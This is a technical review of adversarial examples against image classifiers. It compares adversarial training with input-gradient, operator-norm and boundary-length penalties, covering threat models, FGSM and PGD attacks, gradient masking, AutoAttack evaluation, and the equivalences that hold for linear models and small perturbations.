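# Adversarial training and its regularised alternatives as defences against adversarial examples

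## Adversarial examples and the two ways of training against them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The change can be too small for a person to notice. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates early known attacks of this kind to 1988, and to 2004, when researchers showed that adversarial examples exist for spam filters. In 2013, two groups independently found that they could compute such inputs for neural networks with the same calculus used to train the networks. Most research since then has used image classifiers, partly because pixel values vary almost continuously and gradient methods apply to them directly.

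One way to defend a model is to generate adversarial examples during training and train on them. Another is to train on ordinary inputs and add a penalty to the training objective that makes the model less sensitive to small changes in the input. The two methods are closely related, and under some conditions nearly equivalent, but they can fail in different ways.

### The classifier, its loss and the input gradient

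An image classifier is a function with many adjustable weights, written together as $\theta$. It takes an image $x$, a list of pixel values, and returns one score per class. The class with the highest score is the model's answer. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

The loss, $L(\theta, x, y)$, measures how bad the model's answer is, where $y$ is the correct label. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and about 4.6 when it is 1%. Training computes how the loss changes with each weight, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times.

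The same computation also yields the input gradient, $\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$, which is the derivative of the loss with respect to each pixel value. Each entry measures how fast the loss would rise if that pixel value increased. Attackers use this gradient, which training does not need. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack as the reverse of training, in which the attacker holds the weights fixed and searches for a change to the input that increases the loss.

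The best-known adversarial example is an altered photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) raised or lowered every colour value in the photograph by about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can store, using the sign of the input gradient to choose the direction. The two pictures look identical to a human, but the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered one "gibbon" with 99.3% (pictures and figures reproduced in the University of Idaho's *Introduction to Adversarial Machine Learning*, 2024).

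### What the attacker may change

Any classifier fails if the attacker can replace a photo of a panda with one of a gibbon, so a claim of robustness is meaningless without stated limits on the attacker. The threat model specifies what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows. For images, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) expresses the first two parts as the set of all valid images $z$ whose distance from the original $x$ is at most $\varepsilon$, the perturbation budget. If the model classifies $x$ correctly, an adversarial example is any image in this set that it misclassifies.

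"Distance" needs a norm, which is a rule for measuring the size of a change $\delta$. Three norms matter here.

- The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value.
- The $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary straight-line length: square all the changes, add them up, take the root.
- The $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute changes.

The most common budget in the literature is $\varepsilon = 8/255$ in $\ell_\infty$. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 so that values run from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker change each red, green and blue value by at most 8 levels, so a value of 100 can end up anywhere from 92 to 108. The attacker may change every value in the image by the full 8 levels at once.

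An $\ell_2$ budget works differently because all the pixels share it. In CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, each image has 32 × 32 pixels and so 3,072 colour values. The usual $\ell_2$ budget there is 0.5, which allows a change of about 2.3 levels to every value, or a change of 127 levels, half the whole range, to a single value. An $\ell_1$ budget favours concentrated changes even more, since one large change uses no more of the budget than many small ones with the same sum.

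This makes budgets in different norms hard to compare. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019) suggest keeping the typical change per pixel constant by setting $\varepsilon_p = \varepsilon_\infty d^{1/p}$ for an image with $d$ values. For CIFAR-10, this converts 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$ to about 1.7 in $\ell_2$ and about 96 in $\ell_1$. By that standard, the usual $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 is much tighter than the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget, so a higher score under it is not evidence of a better defence.

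The norm also determines how much a small change can raise the loss. If the loss is approximately linear near $x$, a change $\delta$ raises it by about the dot product of $\delta$ and the input gradient. For an input with three values, a gradient of $(3, -1, 2)$ and a budget of 0.1, the best $\ell_\infty$ attack moves each value by 0.1 in the direction that increases the loss, for a total rise of $0.1 \times (3 + 1 + 2) = 0.6$. The best $\ell_2$ attack moves along the gradient and raises the loss by $0.1 \times \sqrt{14}$, about 0.37. The best $\ell_1$ attack changes only the first value, by 0.1, and raises the loss by 0.3.

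In each case the gain is $\varepsilon$ times some norm of the gradient, and that norm is the dual of the one limiting the attacker:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \nabla_x L \cdot \delta \;=\; \varepsilon \, \|\nabla_x L\|_*$$

The $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ norms are dual to each other, and $\ell_2$ is its own dual. The formula shows that random noise is a poor attack because it pushes some values the harmful way and others the harmless way, so the effects cancel on average. An attacker who knows the gradient's signs can make all 3,072 effects add up. The formula also suggests keeping the dual norm of the gradient small as a defence.

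The last part of the threat model is what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the architecture, the weights and the details of any defence, and can compute input gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and read the outputs, which may include scores or only the final label. NIST also recognises intermediate gray-box cases, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights. Black-box access is still dangerous because attackers can build a substitute model, create adversarial examples for it, and use them against the target. Researchers mostly test defences in the white-box setting because it is closest to the worst case.

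### One step or many

The panda attack is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, the standard one-step attack:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The procedure runs the image through the model, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and moves each input value by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its gradient's sign. It then clips any value outside the valid range to the nearest limit. This takes one forward and one backward pass through the network.

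FGSM is the best possible $\ell_\infty$ attack if the loss is linear over the whole region the attacker can reach. Local linearity is the degree to which the loss meets this condition, and it comes up in almost every comparison of the two defences. Where the loss curves, the gradient at $x$ poorly predicts the loss 8 levels away, so the single long step can overshoot or go in the wrong direction.

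The multi-step attack takes short steps and looks again after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made projected gradient descent (PGD) the reference method. (The name comes from minimisation; an attacker uses it to climb.) For an $\ell_\infty$ budget it repeats

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

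where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$, the projection, returns the image to the allowed region. The steps are:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around $x$.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current point, and move each value by $\alpha$ in the direction of its sign.
3. Clip each value so that it is within $\varepsilon$ of the original, and within the valid range for a pixel.
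4. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with 7 steps of 2 colour levels each and a budget of 8 levels. For example, a colour value that is 100 in the original image and starts at 105 might move to 107. The next step would take it to 109, so the projection brings it back to 108, and a third step lowers it to 106 if the gradient changes sign. For an $\ell_2$ budget, the attacker steps along the gradient itself rather than its sign, and the projection scales the whole change back to length $\varepsilon$ if it is longer.

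Seven steps of PGD take about seven times as much computation as one, and these steps account for most of the computation in training against PGD. PGD is also not guaranteed to find an adversarial example when one exists, because the loss of a neural network has many local peaks and PGD climbs only one of them.

### Measuring robustness, and how it goes wrong

A defended classifier's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that it classifies correctly. Its robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack with a stated budget. An input that the model misclassifies before any attack counts as an error in both. Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, advise researchers to report the two together, since a defence can raise one while lowering the other.

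Without any defence, the gap between clean and robust accuracy is about as large as it can be. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, includes an ordinary CIFAR-10 network for reference. Its accuracy is 94.78% on clean images and 0.0% under attack with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255.

Since an attack can miss adversarial examples, measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is. Gradient masking is an especially misleading form of this problem, in which a model's gradients are useless for finding adversarial examples that do exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes several causes: operations with no usable derivative, randomness in the defence, and computations so deep that the gradient vanishes or explodes.

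A model can also look robust just because its scores are large. Suppose a model gives three classes the scores 5, 3 and 1. Multiplying all its scores by 100 changes none of its decisions, so the model is exactly as easy to fool as before. But the top class now has a probability so close to 1 that the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero in computer arithmetic. PGD then has no gradient to follow and stays where it started, so the model looks robust.

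Several checks can reveal problems with the gradients used in an attack. PGD should beat FGSM, and white-box attacks should beat black-box ones, because in each case the stronger attacker can do everything the weaker one can. A larger perturbation budget should produce more successes, and an attack with an unlimited budget should always succeed. If random sampling finds adversarial examples where PGD found none, something is wrong with the gradients. Athalye and colleagues caution that these checks may not catch every case.

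Gradient masking is a particular worry for penalties on the input gradient, because they penalise only the slope of the loss at $x$. Training can reduce that slope by flattening the loss over the whole region around $x$, which gives real robustness, or only in the immediate neighbourhood of $x$, which leaves the adversarial examples in place but hides them from attacks that rely on the gradient there. The penalty is small in both cases, but a strong attack can usually find the adversarial examples that remain in the second.

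For years the authors of each defence chose and tuned the attacks that they tested it with. NIST describes the outcome as a history of defences that did well against weak attacks and then fell to stronger ones. Croce and Hein saw two specific faults in the usual PGD test, its fixed step size and its reliance on cross-entropy, and a more general one in the lack of variety among attacks. Their answer was AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with all settings fixed in advance:

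- A version of PGD that sets its own step size, run on the cross-entropy loss. It starts with steps of $2\varepsilon$, checks its progress at intervals, and halves the step and returns to the best point so far whenever progress has stalled.
- The same algorithm run on a different loss, which divides the lead of the correct class by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. In the example above this ratio is 2/4 before the scaling and 200/400 after it, so inflated scores no longer hide the gradient. AutoAttack aims this attack at nine wrong classes in turn.
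- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the model's answer instead of the highest loss within a budget.
- Square Attack, a black-box method that tries random changes and keeps those that help. It uses no gradients at all, so masking them does not stop it.

An input counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks in AutoAttack. The fixed settings matter as much as the strength of the attacks, because nobody can weaken the test, deliberately or not, by choosing a bad step size. Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimum test. A model could still resist these four attacks and fail against an adaptive attack, which is designed to defeat a particular defence. RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test, so it also accepts results from adaptive attacks to cover such cases. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench as still the most widely used standardised benchmark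 in the field.

### The two objectives

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on the training data small. Direct adversarial training replaces the loss at each input with the loss at the worst input the attacker could reach from it:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data. In their survey *Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give this as the common formulation of recent methods. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so in practice training uses the loss at a perturbation found by FGSM or PGD, which may be lower than the true maximum. Some versions also include the loss on clean inputs.

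Regularised training keeps the ordinary loss and adds a term:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda \, R(\theta, x, y) \Big]$$

The penalty $R$ measures how sensitive the model is around $x$, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight relative to accuracy. The natural choice for $R$ is the dual norm of the input gradient, $\|\nabla_x L\|_*$, because a straight-line approximation predicts that the loss rises by $\varepsilon$ times this norm. With this choice, the two objectives agree when $\varepsilon$ is small enough. Other penalties measure how sharply the loss curves, or how far it departs from a straight line. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) penalises sensitivity along a small set of directions that it recomputes at each training step, without taking a derivative with respect to the input.

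Direct training depends on a strong attack, because a model trained against a weak search learns to resist only the examples that search finds. A gradient penalty needs no search, but it assumes that the gradient of the loss at $x$ is a good guide to how the loss changes at a distance of $\varepsilon$.

Some methods do both, because they compute their penalty on adversarial examples. One is nuclear-norm adversarial training, which *SORA* (2026) includes among its comparison methods. It first runs a one-step attack from a random start to get $x_{\text{adv}}$, and then minimises

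$$L(f_\theta(x), y) + \lambda \, \big\| f_\theta(x_{\text{adv}}) - f_\theta(x) \big\|_{\text{nuc}}$$

where $f_\theta(x)$ is the model's output and the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, measures the size of the differences in output. The first term is the loss on clean inputs, as in regularised training. But the penalty depends on an attack against the current model, as in direct training, so a weak attack can make this penalty look small when the model is still easy to fool.

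## Linear models and small perturbations, where the two approaches coincide

For a linear model, a formula gives the worst attack within a perturbation budget. Direct adversarial training therefore needs no search for the attack, and we can compare its objective with that of regularised training term by term. We can make a similar comparison for deep networks when the budget is small enough that the loss is approximately linear in the input.

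### Logistic regression

Logistic regression is a linear classifier for two classes, here labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. It multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the results and a constant to get a score, $w \cdot x + b$, and predicts class 1 if the score is positive. The label times the score, $m = y(w \cdot x + b)$, is the margin. A positive margin means a correct answer, and a larger one means a more confident answer. The cross-entropy loss depends on the input only through the margin:

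$$L = \log(1 + e^{-m})$$

Goodfellow and colleagues used this model to work out what adversarial training does. A change $\delta$ to the input changes the margin by $y\, w \cdot \delta$. A lower margin always means a higher loss, so the worst attack within an $\ell_\infty$ budget is $\delta = -\varepsilon\, y\, \mathrm{sign}(w)$. The $i$-th value then takes $\varepsilon |w_i|$ off the margin, and all the values together take off $\varepsilon \|w\|_1$. FGSM finds exactly this attack, because the input gradient of the loss has the signs of $-y\,w$. Direct adversarial training therefore minimises the average of

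$$\log\big(1 + e^{-(m - \varepsilon \|w\|_1)}\big)$$

Goodfellow and colleagues' printed formula also multiplies $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ by the label, which would make the attack help the model on one of the two classes. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, traced this to a missing label in the attack and gave the corrected version above.

The result resembles a much older technique, which adds $\lambda\|w\|_1$ to the loss to keep the weights small. The difference is that adversarial training puts the norm inside the loss function, where its effect depends on the margin. Take $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and weights with an $\ell_1$ norm of 1, so that the attack always lowers the margin by 0.1:

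| Margin | Loss | Loss under attack | Rise | $\varepsilon \times \ell_1$ norm of input gradient | $\varepsilon \times \ell_1$ norm of weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −5 | 5.007 | 5.106 | 0.0994 | 0.0993 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.371 | 0.403 | 0.0321 | 0.0310 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0074 | 0.0007 | 0.0007 | 0.1 |

At a margin of 5, the attack barely raises the loss, which is nearly flat there, but the weight penalty still adds 0.1 to it. The two nearly agree only for inputs that the model gets badly wrong. The loss never rises faster than the margin falls, so the penalty always overstates the damage, which is why Goodfellow and colleagues called it more "worst case" than adversarial training. The overstatement grows with more than two classes, because the penalty is calculated as if the attacker could move each class's score independently, and a single change to the input usually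 cannot be the worst one for every class.

A penalty on the input gradient does much better. The gradient is the weight vector scaled by $-y/(1+e^{m})$, so its norm shrinks as the margin grows. The table's fifth column therefore follows the true rise closely. The remaining gap of about 0.001 at a margin of 0.8 comes from the curvature of the loss.

Goodfellow and colleagues saw an advantage in a penalty that can fade once the model is confident, but Galloway and colleagues disputed that it fades in practice. Whether it fades depends on how the margin $m$ compares with $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. Multiplying all the weights and the constant $b$ by 10 multiplies both quantities by 10, so scaling up the model can drive the attacked loss towards zero only on inputs where $m$ is already larger than $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. This means that $m/\|w\|_1$, the smallest $\ell_\infty$ change that would carry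 the input to the decision boundary, has to exceed $\varepsilon$.

Galloway and colleagues tested this on 3s and 7s from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with a budget of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adversarial training gave about 96% clean accuracy and 71% under FGSM. FGSM is exact for this model, so the other 29% of test images were either already misclassified or within 0.25 of the boundary, and the penalty does not fade for images like those. They also found that much of the training took place in the steep part of the loss, where the penalty acts like one added outside the loss. With a budget of 0.5, the model failed to train.

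Galloway and colleagues preferred weight penalties, which they describe as rescaling the loss, whereas adversarial training shifts the data towards the boundary. Rescaling the loss cannot push all the data onto the wrong side, so training stays stable at any penalty strength. On the same digits, an $\ell_1$ penalty with $\lambda = 3.25$ gave 57% accuracy under the attack at about the same clean accuracy, and $\lambda = 32$ gave 75% under the attack. Goodfellow and colleagues had found the opposite with a deeper MNIST network. Even $\lambda = 0.0025$ on the first layer was too much and left over 5% error on the training set, while adversarial training with a budget of 0.25 worked well. Galloway and colleagues object that this was a single data point. The two results also come from different kinds of model, so neither settles which method is better for the other kind.

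### Many small changes and random noise

The $\ell_1$ norm also explains why changes too small to see can have a large effect. Suppose a linear model has 3,072 weights, one for each colour value in a CIFAR-10 image. If each weight has size 0.02, their $\ell_1$ norm is 61.44. With the usual budget of 8/255, the worst attack lowers the margin by $61.44 \times 8/255 \approx 1.93$, enough to turn a fairly confident correct answer into a wrong one.

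Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. If every value changes by a random amount between $-8/255$ and $8/255$, the standard deviation of the effect on the margin is only

$$0.02 \times \frac{8}{255} \times \sqrt{\frac{3072}{3}} \approx 0.02$$

The attack is therefore about 96 times as strong as a typical draw of noise, and the ratio grows with the square root of the number of input values.

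The damage grows with $\sqrt{d}$ for $d$ inputs, because the typical weight gets smaller as inputs are added. This result, from Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, corrects Goodfellow and colleagues' conclusion that the damage grows in proportion to $d$. Standard initialisation, the random setting of weights before training, gives each weight a size of roughly $1/\sqrt{d}$. For 3,072 inputs that is 0.018, close to the 0.02 in the example. An image with four times as many values would have weights about half the size, so the attack's effect would double to about 3.9, while the effect of noise would stay at 0.02.

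Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the same growth for a wide class of deep networks at initialisation, including convolutional networks but not residual ones, which have shortcut connections. To test whether the growth persists after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighbouring pixels, which adds no information. The $\ell_1$ norm of the input gradient still grew with $\sqrt{d}$. Training against PGD weakened this growth, and when that training was strong enough, the norm no longer grew with $\sqrt{d}$.

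Noise is also a weak thing to train on. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise Is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that adding random noise to the inputs during training amounts to a penalty on the first derivatives of the network's output, when the loss is the squared error. For a linear model that predicts a number, the calculation takes one line. If the noise in each input has mean zero and variance $s^2$, independently of the others, the average squared error is

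$$(y - w \cdot x)^2 + s^2 \|w\|_2^2$$

When the noise is random, the part of its effect on the squared error that is proportional to the noise averages out, leaving only a term in its square. With the weights above and an initial error of 1, uniform noise of up to 8/255 raises the average squared error from 1 to 1.0004. The worst attack of the same size pushes the prediction 1.93 further from the target and raises the squared error to about 8.6. Goodfellow and colleagues found the same thing in a control experiment, in which training on random noise left an MNIST network about as easy to fool as before.

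### Linear regression

The attack in the last calculation has a general form. In linear regression the model predicts a number, $w \cdot x$, and its error on an example is $r = y - w \cdot x$. An attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ can move the prediction by up to $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ in either direction, where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual norm, and will choose the direction that makes the error larger. The worst squared error is therefore

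$$\big(|r| + \varepsilon\|w\|_*\big)^2 = r^2 + 2\varepsilon|r|\,\|w\|_* + \varepsilon^2\|w\|_*^2$$

Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023) started from this formula in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* and also proved a version for any convex loss that meets a mild continuity condition. In that version, which also covers logistic regression, the attacker only has to compare raising the score by $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ with lowering it by the same amount.

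Adversarial training for linear regression resembles the two standard penalties but is not equivalent to either. Ridge regression adds $\lambda\|w\|_2^2$ to the squared error, which shrinks all the weights. Lasso adds $\lambda\|w\|_1$, which tends to set many weights to exactly zero. Training against $\ell_2$ attacks penalises the $\ell_2$ norm, as ridge does, and training against $\ell_\infty$ attacks penalises the $\ell_1$ norm, as lasso does, because $\ell_1$ is the dual of $\ell_\infty$. Adversarial training differs from both because the middle term of the formula multiplies the norm by the size of the error, so the penalty is heavier on examples that the model fits badly.

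Under some conditions this difference disappears. Suppose all the targets are positive, each input variable has mean zero, and the weights are small enough that every prediction stays below its target. Then every error is positive, and the average error equals the average target, $\bar{y}$, whatever the weights are. The middle term becomes $2\varepsilon\bar{y}\|w\|_*$, an ordinary penalty with a constant weight. Ribeiro and colleagues used this to prove that, under these conditions, the adversarially trained model is also a lasso or ridge solution for some $\lambda$, although no formula converts $\varepsilon$ into $\lambda$. They showed that the same result holds approximately, without the condition on the targets, when the inputs are distributed symmetrically around zero.

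Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön (2022), in *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression*, compared adversarial training with lasso and ridge regression on a standard dataset of 442 diabetes patients, using ten variables such as age and blood pressure to predict how far the disease had progressed a year later. As the attack budget grew, training against $\ell_\infty$ attacks set weights to zero much as lasso did. Training against $\ell_2$ attacks resembled ridge regression up to a budget of about 0.3, where all the weights suddenly dropped to zero, whereas ridge weights only decay towards zero.

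Adversarial training also changes suddenly at the other end, when the budget is small and the model has more weights than training examples. Many different weight vectors then fit the data perfectly. The 2023 paper proves that below a certain budget, adversarial training picks the perfect fit with the smallest dual norm. Ridge and lasso only approach such a solution as $\lambda$ goes to zero. The threshold is

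$$\bar\varepsilon = \frac{1}{n\|\hat\alpha\|_\infty}$$

where $n$ is the number of examples and $\hat\alpha$, a vector with one entry per example, solves the dual of the problem of finding the smallest perfect fit.

A single training example shows why the change is abrupt. Let the input have length 1 and the target be 1, and let the model's weights be $a$ times the input, so that its prediction is $a$. Against an $\ell_2$ attack, the worst error for $a$ between 0 and 1 is

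$$(1 - a) + \varepsilon a = 1 - (1 - \varepsilon)a$$

This is a straight line, so its minimum is at one of the ends. For any budget below 1 the best choice is $a = 1$, a perfect fit, and for any budget above 1 it is $a = 0$. Ridge regression gives $a = 1/(1+\lambda)$, which changes smoothly with $\lambda$. Ribeiro and colleagues saw the same jump to zero training error at the predicted threshold on synthetic data with 60 examples and 200 variables.

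Below the threshold, the size of the budget therefore makes no difference. Training at a tenth of the threshold gives the same weights, and so the same robustness, as training at the threshold. The degree of robustness depends on the norm. Ribeiro and colleagues bound the extra error under attack when the attack uses the same norm as training. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks on the smallest $\ell_2$ fit, their bound grows with the square root of the number of weights.

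The error-dependent penalty also makes the budget easier to choose. Lasso's guarantee of a good fit requires setting $\lambda$ in proportion to the noise level in the targets, which is usually unknown. In adversarial training the middle term already scales with the error, so Ribeiro and colleagues could prove a similar guarantee for a budget chosen without knowing the noise level.

In *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, Sabelli (2026) studied how the weights change during training, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues had studied the final solution. Sabelli analysed least squares against $\ell_2$ attacks, with inputs from a single Gaussian distribution centred at zero, a very large number of input variables, and stochastic gradient descent that sees each example once. Under these assumptions, adversarial training follows nearly the same path as ridge regression with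 a learning rate and a penalty that change over time.

Both depend on one ratio, $q = \|w\|_2 / s$, where $s$ is the root-mean-square prediction error. If $\gamma$ is the learning rate that the user sets, the effective values are

$$\gamma_{\text{eff}} = \gamma\Big(1 + \varepsilon\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,q\Big), \qquad \lambda_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\varepsilon^2 + \varepsilon\sqrt{2/\pi}\,/\,q}{1 + \varepsilon\sqrt{2/\pi}\,q}$$

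The factor $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, about 0.8, is the ratio of the average absolute error to $s$ when errors are Gaussian, and it comes from the middle term of the squared-error formula. For a perturbation budget of 0.1, the effective penalty is about 0.80 when $q = 0.1$, 0.083 when $q = 1$ and 0.010 when $q = 10$, so it is strong while the weights are small compared with the error and weak once the model fits well. The effective learning rate rises with $q$ and is 1.8 times the chosen rate at $q = 10$.

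If $q$ converges, the final weights are those of ordinary ridge regression with the limiting value of $\lambda_{\text{eff}}$. A fixed ridge penalty could therefore produce the same model, but choosing it would require knowing the limiting value in advance. The weights stay close to their true values in directions where the inputs vary a lot and shrink strongly where the inputs vary little. Sabelli also found that adversarial training is harder to run. In ordinary least squares without noise, a small enough constant learning rate brings the weights steadily closer to the best ones, but no constant rate guarantees this in adversarial training.

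### Deep networks and the first-order equivalence

A deep network's loss has no such formula, but close to an input it is approximately linear. For a small change $\delta$, a Taylor expansion gives

$$L(x + \delta) = L(x) + \nabla_x L(x) \cdot \delta + \text{terms of order } \varepsilon^2$$

The largest value of the middle term within the budget is $\varepsilon\|\nabla_x L\|_*$. Now suppose that training gives equal weight to the clean input and to the attacked one, as Goodfellow and colleagues did. The average of the two losses is

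$$\tfrac12 L(x) + \tfrac12 L(x + \delta) \approx \tfrac12 L(x) + \tfrac12\big(L(x) + \varepsilon\|\nabla_x L\|_*\big) = L(x) + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\|\nabla_x L\|_*$$

To first order, training on half clean and half adversarial examples is the same as training on clean examples with a penalty of weight $\varepsilon/2$ on the dual norm of the input gradient (Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, Proposition 3). Training only on adversarial examples would give the penalty a weight of $\varepsilon$. With $\ell_2$ attacks, the penalty corresponds to double backpropagation, a method from 1991.

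The expansion drops everything that depends on the curvature of the loss. The largest of these terms is $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. It grows with the square of the budget, so doubling the budget doubles its size relative to the gradient term. Curvature penalties target this term directly. In the logistic example at a margin of 0.8, the gradient predicts a rise in loss of 0.031 for a budget of 0.1, and the true rise is 0.032. For a budget of 1, the gradient predicts 0.31, but the true rise is 0.43. The error is mild here because a linear model's gradient always points the same way, whereas a deep network's can change direction within the budget.

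Simon-Gabriel and colleagues checked the equivalence by experiment. They trained many copies of one small network on CIFAR-10, with six convolutional layers and a final linear one, varying the training method and its strength. The methods included:

- penalties on the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ norms of the input gradient
- half-and-half training against one-step $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ attacks
- training against seven-step PGD
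- the cross-Lipschitz penalty, another gradient-based penalty, from Hein and Andriushchenko

They then attacked every network with PGD, using a fixed $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5% of the pixel range, or about 1.3 colour levels out of 255. This budget was separate from the strengths used in training.

At each training strength, each gradient penalty gave nearly the same gradient norm, clean accuracy and vulnerability as the corresponding adversarial training. Even PGD training gave the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability as the gradient penalties. Only the cross-Lipschitz penalty did clearly worse, at high strengths. Across all the methods, a network's average gradient norm alone predicted its vulnerability almost perfectly.

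Penalising the $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient also lowered the $\ell_2$ norm, and vice versa, because the two norms were nearly proportional in these networks. The choice between them therefore made little difference once the penalty strengths were rescaled.

This is good evidence for the equivalence at small budgets, but the network was small and the test budget was only about a sixth of the usual 8/255. At 8/255, the curvature term would be about six times as large relative to the gradient term if the curvature stayed the same, so we can't conclude from this experiment that a gradient penalty would still match PGD training there. Gradient norms were also much larger on test images than on training images, and the gap widened during training, so a penalty computed on training images is a limited guide to the slope of the loss elsewhere.

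### Operator norms

The input gradient describes how one number, the loss, responds to a change in the input. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, considered all the class scores at once. The Jacobian, $J$, is the matrix of derivatives of every score with respect to every input value. Its operator norm is the largest change in the scores that an input change of size 1 can produce:

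$$\|J\|_{p,q} = \max_{\|v\|_p = 1} \|Jv\|_q$$

When both norms are $\ell_2$, this is the largest singular value of $J$. The usual way to compute it is the power method, which starts from a random direction, multiplies it by $J$ and then by the transpose of $J$, rescales the result, and repeats. A PGD attack is very similar, because each step runs the input forward through the network and then backpropagates a gradient, which also multiplies by the transpose of $J$.

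Roth and colleagues proved that PGD training is equivalent to penalising this operator norm at each training input, under three conditions:

- The network is piecewise linear, as networks with the common ReLU activation are, and the whole region that the attacker can reach lies within one linear piece.
- The attack's step size goes to infinity, so that each step forgets the previous position and keeps only the new direction.
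- The attacker maximises the distance between the clean and the attacked scores, measured in $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$, where standard PGD uses the cross-entropy.

The first condition is strict, since a deep network has very many linear pieces. But the result requires only a roughly constant Jacobian, which training helps to produce. On CIFAR-10, with a seven-layer convolutional network, both PGD training and the operator-norm penalty made the network far more linear around the data. The linear approximation then held for perturbations up to about the size used in training.

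In that experiment, and in one with a larger residual network, the penalties were tuned to match the clean accuracy of PGD training. The operator-norm penalty gave the same robustness to ten-step attacks as PGD training. A penalty on the norms of the weight matrices, which limits the network's sensitivity everywhere, hardly helped. Like the added penalty in logistic regression, it acts on the weights without regard to the data. The operator-norm penalty doesn't save computation, because running the power method at every input takes about as much computation as PGD.

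Roth and colleagues also argue that gradient penalties and one-step training cannot protect well against multi-step attacks. A single gradient is like one round of the power method, which usually gives a poor estimate of the most damaging direction. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, by contrast, found that gradient penalties did as well as PGD training. They tested only very small perturbations, which probably explains much of the difference, because extra attack steps gain little when the loss is nearly linear over the allowed perturbations.

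### The length of the decision boundary

Another equivalence holds at any budget $\varepsilon$, for a more idealised problem with two classes, a loss that counts errors, and a classifier that can divide the input space into any two regions. An attack on a correctly classified input succeeds only if the input lies within $\varepsilon$ of the decision boundary. The error rate under attack is therefore the ordinary error rate plus the share of inputs that are correctly classified but this close to the boundary.

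Those inputs fill a strip along the boundary. When $\varepsilon$ is small, their share is roughly $\varepsilon$ times the length of the boundary, weighting each stretch by the density of data near it. In more than two dimensions, "length" means surface area. *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (2021) made this precise by writing adversarial training as ordinary training plus a "nonlocal perimeter", a measure of boundary length computed over the whole strip.

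*Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning* (2022) analysed adversarial training as the budget shrinks to zero. Often several classifiers share the lowest possible ordinary error. For instance, if both classes are equally common throughout some region, the boundary can cross it anywhere without changing the error. Among these classifiers, adversarial training converges to the one with the shortest weighted boundary, provided that this boundary is smooth enough. So even a vanishing budget affects which classifier is selected, just as a small budget in linear regression selected one perfect fit among many.

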